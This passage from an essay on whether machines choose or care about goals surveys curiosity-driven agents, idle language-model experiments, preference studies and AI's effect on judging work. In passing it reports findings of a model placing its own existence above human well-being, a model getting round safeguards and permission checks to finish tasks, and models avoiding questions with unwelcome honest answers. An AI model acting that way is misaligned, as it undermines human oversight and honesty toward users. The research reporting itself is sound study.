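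The argument against machines having a will would be that a will requires preferences about which of one's goals to act on, and machines have only the goals. Deep Blue had even less than a wanton, a being with desires but no such preferences, because it did not have two desires that could conflict.

However, it does not seem difficult to build the structure Frankfurt describes. Engineers could give a program several goals and a second part that reviews them, drops some and strengthens others according to a standard. The standard would come from the engineers, but that doesn't count against the program on Frankfurt's account, because he does not ask where a person's higher preferences came from. He thought his view was compatible with something outside the person having caused them all.

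Critics of Frankfurt object that the higher preference is just another preference. The philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why it should represent the person more than the craving does, and whether someone couldn't be a wanton about that preference too. The same question applies to the reviewing part of the program, and more computing wouldn't answer it. One possible answer is that the higher preference counts because the person cares about it, which leads back to Haugeland. Frankfurt's account therefore makes choosing look like something engineers could build, but does little to explain caring.

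### Which purposes does work require?

Most work doesn't require the worker to choose the goal or care about it. Accountants don't decide whether there should be an income tax, and a client who gets a correct return has no reason to complain if the accountant found the work boring. Kasparov is right that machines have instructions, but so do most employees. To automate a task of this kind, a machine only needs to steer toward a goal and meet a standard that somebody else has set.

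Some of the failures of 2026 that look like a lack of purpose had other causes. The agent that delivered a misshapen 3D model of a bathroom had a clear goal but lacked the necessary skill, and a stronger will would not have helped.

Choosing matters more where nobody can state the goal at the start. In his interview, Deutsch gives the example of gardeners who start with no fixed idea of the garden and work out what it should be as they go. Much professional work is like this, from designing a building to writing an article. But a gardener working for a client still has an assigned goal, to make a garden the client will like. A machine could pursue that goal by trying out plans, asking questions and adjusting to the answers and results. It would constantly revise its own goals without choosing, in the strong sense, the purpose they served.

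A gardener working on their own garden has no client. The garden is good if the gardener comes to like it, and deciding what to like is a large part of the work. The same is true of founders deciding what a company should exist to do, voters deciding between hospitals and lower taxes, and scientists deciding which puzzle is worth ten years of work. In these cases, the objection that machines have no purposes of their own is strong, for two separate reasons.

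A decision may belong to a particular person. A patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one can use a program to find out which choice people like them usually make, or even which they are likely to regret. The program might be right, but if it decided without asking, it would take away the patient's choice rather than automate the patient's task. The same would be true if the program had a will, as it is of a doctor who decides without asking. So the decision stays with the patient for reasons unrelated to what the machine lacks.

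The other reason applies where anyone may propose a goal and the difficulty is finding a good one. As with research taste, a machine could do much of this without a will, by predicting what people will come to value. It would do worst where the standard for judging goals has to change. Campaigners for women's suffrage persisted for decades while most people disagreed with them, but a system that took its goals from current opinion would have dropped the demand.

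A system whose goals came from somewhere other than its users might persist, but people who hire a worker to set goals want to know that they can live with those goals. Most of the pressure on developers is therefore to build machines that accept correction rather than the disobedient mind that Deutsch describes. If machines with wills of their own are possible, employers may not want to buy them, and by Deutsch's account they would have no right to own them.

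Caring is part of the task in only a few kinds of work. Someone who visits a dying friend and feels nothing has not done the job, even if they say the right things. Nursing and teaching are partly like this, depending on what patients and pupils want from their nurses and teachers. People's beliefs about their helper also matter in these cases, since those who know that a machine is comforting them may not feel comforted.

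More often, people want workers who care because they expect them to take more care over the work and keep their promises. Dennett argued, in the same 2019 collection as Deutsch's essay, that a robot can't make a credible promise because anyone can copy and restore its program, so it has no reason to fear a penalty. Deutsch disagreed, arguing that a copy needs hardware, which costs money, and that a court could fine an AGI as it fines people. He also doubted that fear of punishment is the main reason people keep their word.

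Employers don't have to wait for that argument to be settled. The law can hold a company to its promises, although the company feels nothing, because it has money to lose. A firm that supplies an agent can likewise accept liability for the agent's mistakes, which gives the customer somebody to sue. That would be enough for most contracts, even though it does not make the agent care.

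## What do machines do when nobody gives them a task?

Since the early 1990s, researchers have built programs that find something to do without instructions. Since 2025, several groups have also left language models running with no task and recorded what they did. This work can be used to check whether existing machines steer towards outcomes nobody requested, whether they choose their own goals, and whether anything matters to them.

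### Curiosity as a reward

Engineers usually reward a learning program for doing something they want, such as winning a game. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the program for errors in its own predictions. The program predicts what it will observe after each move, then compares the prediction with what it observes. It receives a reward equal to the size of the error and uses the error to improve its later predictions. It therefore learns to go where its predictions are poor, which is often where it has the most to learn. Researchers also call such a program an agent, although it contains no language model.

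In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents that received only a curiosity reward, with none for points, learned to play many Atari games. Game designers tend to lead players from one new thing to the next, so an agent that seeks novelty often makes progress in the game. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep rallies going.

The method fails when the agent finds something nobody could predict. Suppose it can watch either a clock that chimes in a complicated but regular pattern or a television showing static.

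| Look | Error on the clock | Error on the static | Drop in error, clock | Drop in error, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 7 | – | – |
| Second | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for its prediction error looks at the clock once, then watches the static forever, because the static gives a reward of 7 every time. The usual remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its error instead. The static then gives no reward, while the clock gives 4, then 2, then 1. Once the agent has learned the clock's pattern, the clock gives no reward either, and the agent does better to look for something else it can learn. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this remedy to Schmidhuber and to later work by Kaplan and Oudeyer.

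*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests both rewards on a grid of 900 squares. Half the squares are predictable, and the others each show 200 new random binary digits on every visit. The best guess for a random digit is one half, which is always off by one half, so the total error on a random square stays near √(200 × 0.5²), or 7.07, however long the agent trains. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for error still had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable squares, about what random squares would give. The agent rewarded for progress had reduced its error there to 2.94.

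When the 2018 researchers put a noisy television in a maze, it slowed learning drastically, but some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. More sophisticated rewards can also trap agents. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes one that would not hold an agent in front of a television flipping between a few preset images, but could hold it forever in front of one that showed an endless series of new images.

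Curious agents direct their own exploration, seeking out learnable things in places their makers never described. They do not choose to be curious, because an engineer wrote the formula for their curiosity and they cannot revise it. People did not choose to be curious either, but they can decide that a subject isn't worth their time even while they are still learning about it.

### Programs that set their own goals

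A curious agent has one fixed goal, to be surprised or to learn. Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and their colleagues work on agents that choose many goals for themselves and practise reaching them. They call these agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". By their definition, a robot that only follows instructions is not autotelic, however many instructions it understands.

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how an agent can learn by setting its own goals. The agent observes its situation, draws a goal from a set of possible goals, tries to reach it and stores what happened. It then scores its own attempt and adjusts its behaviour. A robot arm trying to put a red block on a blue one might only push the red block to the left. It can store that attempt as a successful example of pushing a block to the left,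 so it can learn from failures too. Finally, the agent updates its rule for picking goals. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022) explain in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* that an agent with a good rule makes its own curriculum, moving from easy goals to harder ones until it has mastered everything it can achieve.

The agent chooses its goals only in a limited sense. It adopts and drops them without help, but engineers usually supply the set it draws from, and once it exhausts that set it has nothing left to do. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) also notes that most such agents learned alone, with no teacher or companions, and that very few researchers had worked on combining small skills into larger ones.

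Open-ended search has no final objective and is meant to keep producing new results. It keeps whatever is new and interesting and builds on it, because a result that looks useless today may lead to something nobody could have aimed for. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argued for this approach in 2015. It is hard to define what counts as interesting, but language models offer one way around this because they can write a goal in words instead of choosing one from a fixed set.

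*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a language-model agent of this kind. The user can send it messages, but the agent sets its own tasks. It could consult its own source code, keep notes and work on multi-step projects with no fixed end. The paper acknowledges that the implementation has limits and claims only that the agent appears to choose its own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that language models do not choose goals as people do.

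### Language models with nothing to do

Engineers designed all these agents to look for goals. An ordinary language model was trained to continue text and then to help users, so it is less obvious what it will do when no user asks for anything.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models of that year three times each. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent received what it wrote at the end of each cycle as a private note in the next. The agent could store notes and message a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. It could not browse the web or run programs.

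In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent based on OpenAI's o3 studied how ants find food, invented an algorithm in which simulated ants also lay a repellent scent, wrote a program to test it and found four bugs by reading the code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One based on Gemini predicted that its first act in the next cycle would be to message the operator, then opened its notes instead and recorded the prediction as false. In the other seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. The pattern depended largely on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. No agent asked for more abilities, complained about its limits or tried to continue past the end of its run.

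Szeider thinks that training on human text is the most plausible explanation for all this. The prompt probably contributed too. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to proactively choose what to explore, so the agents chose their topics, but exploring was in effect the assignment.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found that models were mostly inactive. They gave ten models, mostly small or older, the files of four imaginary public services, including a hospital planning its ward staffing and a city dividing up a participatory budget. The files contained matters that needed attention, such as undecided reviews and gaps in the records. In 1,800 runs the prompt was open-ended, for example "Do what you want."

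| | Open prompt | Told to write a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that read the service's records | 97% | 50% |
| Runs that produced something or set themselves a task | 19% | 86% |

In four out of five open runs, the agent wrote no file and kept going until it reached the 50-turn limit or ran out of time, often rereading files it had already opened. Having files in the workspace made little difference to how much the agents did, since 16% of open runs in an empty workspace produced something. Telling the agent to look at the files and "see what needs doing" did not help much either.

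Doing nothing might be the right response for an assistant that nobody has authorised to change a hospital's records, but only 0.8% of the open runs included a statement that the files should stay as they were. In 32%, agents stated that they needed an instruction, but the setup gave them no way to ask a user for one, which explains some of the inactivity. Initiative varied greatly between models, and more of it did not always help. Apertus, a small Swiss model, produced something in 90% of its open runs, but mostly boilerplate. When told to see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the waiting matters in 87% of its runs, and in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

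*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports similar behaviour in deployed personal agents with memory and access to tools. The agents very rarely acted on their own initiative and kept asking their operators for detailed instructions, even when an operator had told them to act autonomously. Technical faults may explain part of this, but the behaviour continued after the researchers fixed the setup.

Newer models do more when they have no task. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, told 20 models that they had free time. Each wrote 20 essays on anything it liked, and an automated reader labelled 336 of the 400 "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common topics, and few essays were informative or instructive, the kinds users mostly request. When given a command line and web search, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures, while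 GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The more capable models took more actions and covered more topics, though no session lasted longer than ten turns.

Two models left to talk to each other can also repeatedly end up in the same state. Anthropic reported in 2025 that conversations between copies of Claude drifted towards what it called a "spiritual bliss" state, in which messages become meditative and then shrink to symbols. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that four models from four companies reached this state within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. This is weak evidence that the models were steering towards it, because each message makes a similar reply more likely, so a conversation could drift there without either model aiming for it. It would be stronger evidence if the models returned to the state after somebody changed the subject.

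### Choosing between two options

A machine that doesn't act when left alone may still have preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for them by asking 23 models to choose between two outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They drew the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes and repeated each question with the order swapped.

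They then asked whether a single scale of value could reproduce the choices. In their model, every outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for wavering. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

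If a model prefers a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a book and a book to a parrot, its preferences form a cycle, and no scale can represent them. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of options. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of triples, and the share fell as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that values emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense" and do not merely echo opinions from the training data. They also found troubling values, including cases where a model placed its own existence above human well-being.

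Consistent answers alone don't show that a model has preferences. Someone who ranks cities by temperature will also rank them consistently, but may not like warm weather. A model could answer consistently because it draws on a stable picture of what a certain kind of speaker would say.

Later experiments tested how stable these preferences are. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same kind of question while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Broad rankings held, but finer ones changed, and the rate at which a model traded one good for another typically changed by a factor of 2.47. With a shift of that size, a model that treated ten lives in one country as equal to one in another while writing an essay could treat 25 as equal to one while writing a video script. Rewording the question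 had a much smaller effect. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), some of the 30 models shifted their choices by more than 20 percentage points when the scenario changed, while others barely shifted. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single model's choices may mix several different rankings, which could explain these shifts.

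All these choices were hypothetical, but Wang and colleagues made their 20 models carry out the task they picked. In one test, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit, or writing 8 or 16 metaphors. They chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative, even when the tedious and creative jobs were equally long, and this gap was larger in more capable models. In another test, models almost always preferred questions designed to draw out the kind of essay they write in their free time over questions people had posted on Quora. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

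These results are better evidence of choosing than the hypothetical answers, because the choice determined what the model did next. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain the results, since users want help with dull work and developers reward models for doing it.

### Do preferences motivate?

People usually work for what they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven language models do too. They first measured each model's preferences among outcomes such as policies and numbers of lives saved. A scale fitted to those preferences predicted new choices correctly 94% of the time. They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, a translation or a report on a technical failure, and told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had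 ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which kind of outcome had been offered.

| Condition that should improve the work | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|
| Reward is an outcome the model prefers | 51.2% |
| Prompt urges the model to do its best | 76.8% |

Offering the models a reward they preferred made no detectable difference to their work. Simply urging them to do better did improve it, so the reward's lack of effect can't be explained by the models already doing their best or the judges failing to recognise better work. The work got worse when the prize would have funded something harmful, perhaps because developers train models to avoid assisting harm, so the stated consequences did affect the output in some cases.

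The null result may have other explanations. A model may work equally carefully whether or not it favours the sponsor, as a professional translator may for clients she likes and dislikes, or it may treat a sponsor in a prompt as fiction. Still, the finding counts against treating a consistent ranking of outcomes as a set of goals, because the models' ranking did not make them try harder.

AI companies also test their models' preferences. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, choose between pairs of tasks drawn from 3,600 invented ones. According to *Task Preferences*, an outside summary of the company's report, the best predictors of its choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. It was the first of Anthropic's models to favour tasks with more room for independent exploration. Developers train models to be helpful and harmless, so the first two results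 are unsurprising. The preference for difficult tasks is harder to explain, but training on increasingly hard problems may produce it.

Safety tests have sometimes found models pursuing goals that nobody requested, but this seems rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safeguards or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored cases, and that it did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal.

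### Agents that start unasked

Companies now sell agents that begin work without a request. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things through a user's connected accounts. Earlier products include ChatGPT Pulse, which delivers personalised updates without waiting for a prompt, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Knows What You Need Before You Ask*. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo of OpenAI wrote that the company was moving beyond chat because users had to give specific instructions and know what the AI could do.

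An agent can start work without a request and still be responding to a trigger. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts when its user has been away for 30 minutes. Overnight it chooses its own jobs, but only from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement, and its policy allows only reports, new tools and reversible maintenance. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work can start on a schedule or when an event occurs. In The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, the company stresses that the user decides what the agent can access and when it needs approval.

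An agent can anticipate someone's wishes without having a purpose of its own. A good secretary who books a train before the boss thinks of it shows initiative and, in the ordinary sense, chooses what to do. But the booking serves the boss's trip, and if the boss cancels the trip, the secretary has no further reason to want the ticket. An agent like Dots also chooses the means and the timing, but its standard of success is still what the user wants. The secretary has goals outside work that no employer set, and nothing comparable is known of the agent.

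However, when the user's wishes are unclear, the agent's own tendencies will shape its guesses about them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that models' estimates of what a person would pay for various things are not consistent with any single set of preferences. An agent with the aversion to tedium that Wang and colleagues measured might suggest an interesting trip but never sort the receipts. The user might not notice this bias.

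*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses the term "free agents" for systems that pursue their own interests with no assigned role. It finds that none truly exists yet and expects there to be few, because there is no clear justification for building them and they could be unpredictable.

### Preference or imitation?

These findings can be read as showing that a preference produced by training is still a preference. Wang and colleagues take this view in a limited sense. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, leave open whether the models experience anything, and compare the models' private preferences with those of individual people. The argument about borrowed goals supports their view, because people also get their likes and dislikes from somewhere.

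The other reading is that the models reproduce what people write. People with free time write reflective essays about memory and silence but rarely about converting temperatures, and stories about thinking machines often show them wondering about their own nature. A model trained on this material might choose metaphors over arithmetic because it imitates that writing, without having any preference of its own.

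Knowing where a preference came from would help but would not decide between these readings, since a learned dislike can be real. Researchers could train two models on text that is identical except that one set omits complaints about boring work, and see whether the aversion disappears. Wang and colleagues had no access to the models before developers trained them as assistants, so they could not test even which stage of training produced the aversion.

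It is more useful to ask whether the preference persists outside the situation in which someone measured it. A model's aversion to tedium might only be part of a role, like the meanness of a generous actor who plays a miser. In that case, the aversion should vanish when the prompt gives the model another role, and the model should do nothing to avoid tedium unless someone offers it a choice. If the model has the preference in a fuller sense, the aversion should persist when the role changes. The model should also give something up to avoid the dull task, and look for another way out when the experimenter removes the easy one.

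By those tests, the evidence up to late 2026 leans towards imitation for many of the measured values, since they shift with the kind of text being written and do not make a model work harder. It leans against imitation for broad rankings, which hold when the context changes, and for the choice of tasks, where models act on their preferences. Nobody has yet run all of the tests on the aversion to tedium, and because results change as models become more capable, those from older models may soon be out of date.

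A model that passed all these tests would have shown only that it steers and chooses. To find out whether it cares, researchers mostly have to rely on what it writes about itself. Szeider had six models rate how much experience the agents in his 18 runs had, on a scale from 1 to 10. Some records received scores from 1 to 9 depending on the rater. GPT-5 gave its own runs 1, and Gemini gave its own 8.3. Anthropic found its Mythos 5.1 model mildly positive about its circumstances and highly consistent across interviews, but the model often added that it might be answering positively only because Anthropic had trained it to.

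## If people keep only the choosing and judging, how much work is that?

Even if no machine ever has a will, people could run short of paid work, because choosing a goal and approving a result usually take far less time than the work in between. A client can spend an hour writing a brief that keeps an animator busy for a week. If a machine does the animation, people only write the brief and judge the result. The number of jobs this leaves depends on how many such decisions there are and how long they take.

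### Passing problems upwards

Firms reserved expert judgement for unusual problems long before machines could supply any. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano proposed that firms have hierarchies because experts' time is limited. Junior workers solve the common problems and pass the rare ones up to someone who knows more, so a senior lawyer doesn't spend the morning on a standard lease. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) explain this theory of knowledge hierarchies in *Transformative AI and Firms*, and quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors in the 1920s, as saying "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

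Garicano's *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025) gives a simple model with two main quantities, the share of problems a worker can solve and the time an expert needs to help with each of the others. Suppose workers solve 80% of problems, and helping with one takes the expert a tenth as long as a worker spends on a problem. For every 100 problems, workers then spend 100 units of time and the expert spends 2 units helping with the 20 they can't solve, so one expert can support 50 workers.

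Now suppose a machine replaces the workers and is exactly as good as they were. The expert still spends 2 units on the hard cases, but the other 100 units of human work disappear. The firm would need 51 times as many problems to employ as many people as before. If the machine improves until it solves 95% of the problems, the expert needs only half a unit, and the firm would need 204 times as many problems as it had at first.

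This calculation assumes that whoever is stuck knows it and asks for help. The agents in the Remote Labor Index tended to be too optimistic about their own work, so an expert could not safely wait for them to ask. Checking all 100 answers, at a twentieth of a unit each, would alone take the expert 5 units. Experts therefore have more to do when the machines are unreliable, but still much less than the workers used to do.

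### Questions far from any known answer

Some problems reach the top of the hierarchy, where nobody knows the answer either. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) ask who would work on these problems if there were what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called "a country of geniuses in a data center".

In this model, questions are points on a line, each with a number as its answer. Neighbouring questions have similar answers, but the answer drifts at random along the line. Suppose a doctor knows the right dose of a drug for patients who weigh 60 and 100 kilograms. If ten kilograms count as one unit of distance, these known points are 4 units apart. A patient of 80 kilograms is 2 units from each. A patient of 120 kilograms is also 2 units from the nearest known point, but the doctor knows no dose for anyone heavier.

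If the dose follows a random path, the uncertainty (the variance of the best guess) is 2 for the heavier patient, equal to the distance. For the patient in the middle it is 2 × 2 / 4, or 1, because the path also has to reach the known dose for 100 kilograms. Filling a gap is therefore easier than going beyond what anyone knows. An earlier model by Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider covers both cases. Agrawal and colleagues simplify it to a single known answer in the middle of a line of length 1, so the uncertainty equals the distance d from that answer.

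A routine worker, such as a paralegal applying precedent, uses the known answer as a guess for nearby questions. At distance d from the known answer, the guess is worth 1 − d/q, where q is the distance beyond which guessing is worse than not answering. A genius can work out the exact answer to any question, but the effort rises with the square of the distance, so the answer is worth 1 − ηd² after subtracting that effort. An AI genius does the same with more effort, so η_AI is higher than η. The table uses q = 0.25, η = 2 and η_AI = 4.

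| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius | Human genius's lead over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Before AI, there are too few geniuses to answer every question, so a manager assigns them where they add the most compared with a routine worker. Here that is at a distance of 0.25, the point where routine workers stop being useful and geniuses still cost little. Many of the most distant questions go unanswered.

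The manager then gets an unlimited supply of AI geniuses. In the short run, the manager leaves the routine workers where they are. AI takes over the nearer questions that human geniuses used to answer, and the human geniuses move to the furthest ones, where their lead is greatest. In the long run, the manager reassigns everyone. Routine workers lose all their questions if η_AI is at most 1/q², which is 16 here, so an AI genius could displace routine workers even if it were eight times as costly as a human genius.

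Suppose there are enough human geniuses to answer a tenth of all questions. Before AI, routine workers and geniuses together answer about 57% of the questions. After AI, every question gets an answer, but people answer only 10%.

Even that tenth depends on AI geniuses never being better than human ones. If η_AI fell below η, people would have no lead at any distance. The model also treats difficulty as a single scale from familiar to novel, which doesn't fit 2026 models well. GPT-6 Astra settled a conjecture that had been open since 1931, but models from the same year couldn't produce an acceptable floor plan, a very familiar kind of problem.

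The model also includes little of the choosing and judging. Questions arrive on their own, and the manager knows how hard each one is and who should get it without spending any time working that out. In a real firm, deciding what to ask and whom to trust with it might be most of what people still do.

### What stays scarce

Garicano's comment on *Genius on Demand* starts from a puzzle. AI tools help novices most, as they did in the call centres, yet payroll data show fewer young people in the jobs most exposed to AI. He thinks comparing the price of a person with that of a machine cannot explain both facts, and asks what will be scarce once AI is everywhere. The answer depends on whether AI can finish a problem without any human involvement, and on whether there is more computing power than there are problems worth solving.

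| Situation | Who works | Who earns the money |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power is scarce | Everyone. People who know less than the AI work with its help, and people who know more solve what it cannot | People earn because their time saves computing |
| Computing is plentiful and AI can work alone | Only people who know more than the AI | Mostly the owners of the problems |
| Computing is plentiful but every problem needs a person | Everyone, assisting the AI | Workers, at wages that are closer together |

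His example of the last situation is radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and within a year programs beat radiologists on some tests. But real cases vary more than test images and hospitals are liable for mistakes, so a person stays involved in every case. When Garicano wrote in September 2025, demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs. A radiologist's job depends less on how much the radiologist outperforms the machine than on whether the hospital is allowed to work without a radiologist.

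The number of problems is not fixed, either. Garicano compares the value of giving AI a clean task with the cost of creating that task from a messy need, which involves specifying the job, finding the data and verifying the result. If a solved problem is worth 1 and AI solves 80% of them, giving it a task is worth 0.8 on average. If preparing the task costs 0.3, entrepreneurs will keep creating tasks until computing becomes scarce and sells for the remaining 0.5, and people's time will keep its value too. If preparing it costs 0.9, nobody creates new tasks, AI does the existing ones, and people who know less than the AI lose their work.

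Expensive judgement can reduce the work left for people, because specifying and verifying a task are largely judgement, and a task that costs too much to specify and verify is never created. But the cost of preparing a task is often somebody's wage. If that cost halves because people spend half as long on each task, the number of tasks must double to keep their total hours the same. Garicano assumes that entrepreneurs can keep creating tasks at the same cost, and cites personalised education, continuous medical care and scientific discovery as signs of how much is left to do. His proof does not address whether customers would pay for enough of these things.

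### The last fifth of the job

Suppose a job takes ten hours, with eight spent on drafting and two on deciding what to draft and whether it is good enough. If a machine makes the drafting ten times faster, drafting takes 0.8 hours and the whole job takes 2.8, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even instant drafting would leave the two hours of deciding, so the job could be at most five times faster. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law.

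| Share of the job that speeds up | Ten times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Deciding and checking used to take 20% of the working day and now take about 71%, even though each job needs the same amount of both. The profession will stay the same size only if customers want about 3.6 times as many drafts.

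Economists call a step like this a weak link. The best-known version of the idea is Michael Kremer's, from 1993. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because excellent work on every other part did not make up for one bad one. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has applied the idea to AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises his work as saying that research steps that are hard to improve limit how much AI can speed up the production of ideas, and that weak links can keep economic growth from accelerating as one might expect after automation. This requires the tasks to be complements, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a lack of another.

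One reply is that a weak link limits output only while it remains. If automation reduces the share of the work that people must do from 20% to 10% and then to 5%, the greatest possible speed-up rises from 5 to 10 to 20 times. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

Firms also reorganise. Chatterji and colleagues describe a firm as a network of steps that turn inputs into a product. Managers can speed up one step or find a different path through the network. The researchers expect the easiest gains near the end of a process, where few slower steps remain. Building a new path takes people away from current production, which gives an opening to new firms that have no old path to replace.

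At the software company that told its engineers to double their output, reviewers could not keep up, and programs took over much of the reviewing. Human review was a bottleneck only while the company required it. The change removed some of the judging work instead of giving people more time for it, and quality did not drop suddenly.

### More code, not many more programs

Software is the best place to measure weak links, because developers record every stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption might have been using AI privately.

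The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, the agents that followed write and edit code alongside the developer, and the newest agents work on tasks alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three on a developer's output.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
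| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages where people still review code and decide what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. When the elasticity is below 1, even unlimited AI output adds only a limited amount to the final product if human effort stays the same.

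A simplified calculation shows how severe 0.25 is. Suppose a program's value depends equally on code A and human effort H, as in

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If H stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and unlimited code raises it by 26%. Almost all the benefit comes from the first doubling, and only more human effort, or a machine that can do part of H, would add much more.

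The researchers also looked at new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, though hardly at all in one of the four. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the marketplaces, and a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them, and the researchers can't tell which from the data.

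Releases are an imperfect measure of output, because a single release can contain one new feature or five. The study infers the human bottleneck from the way gains shrink between stages, without observing how people spent their time. It covers mostly public code and leaves out software that companies write for themselves, the kind the 802 developers worked on. Still, the app store results weaken the case that easier production will create a lot of valuable work for human judges, because producers made more apps but customers did not give more attention to choosing among them.

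### Fewer people starting out

Payroll records give the most detailed picture of what has happened to jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data on millions of American workers from ADP, a payroll company. They grouped occupations by their exposure to AI and tracked employment in each group by age from the release of ChatGPT.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (August 2026) extended the data to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs, but a growing gap among people aged 22 to 25. Their employment had fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap had been 15%. Experienced workers showed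 no comparable gap. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than losing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to get help with them.

The 2026 version is more relevant to judgement because it separates occupations by the kind of knowledge they need. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect from Autor's reading of Polanyi.

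However, it doesn't show that machines can't do the experienced workers' jobs. When a company adjusts by not hiring, the people it already employs look safe whatever their skills. Seniority, knowledge of one company, or the cost of dismissing them might also protect older workers. If AI improved enough to replace them, the first sign might again be that companies didn't fill their posts when they left.

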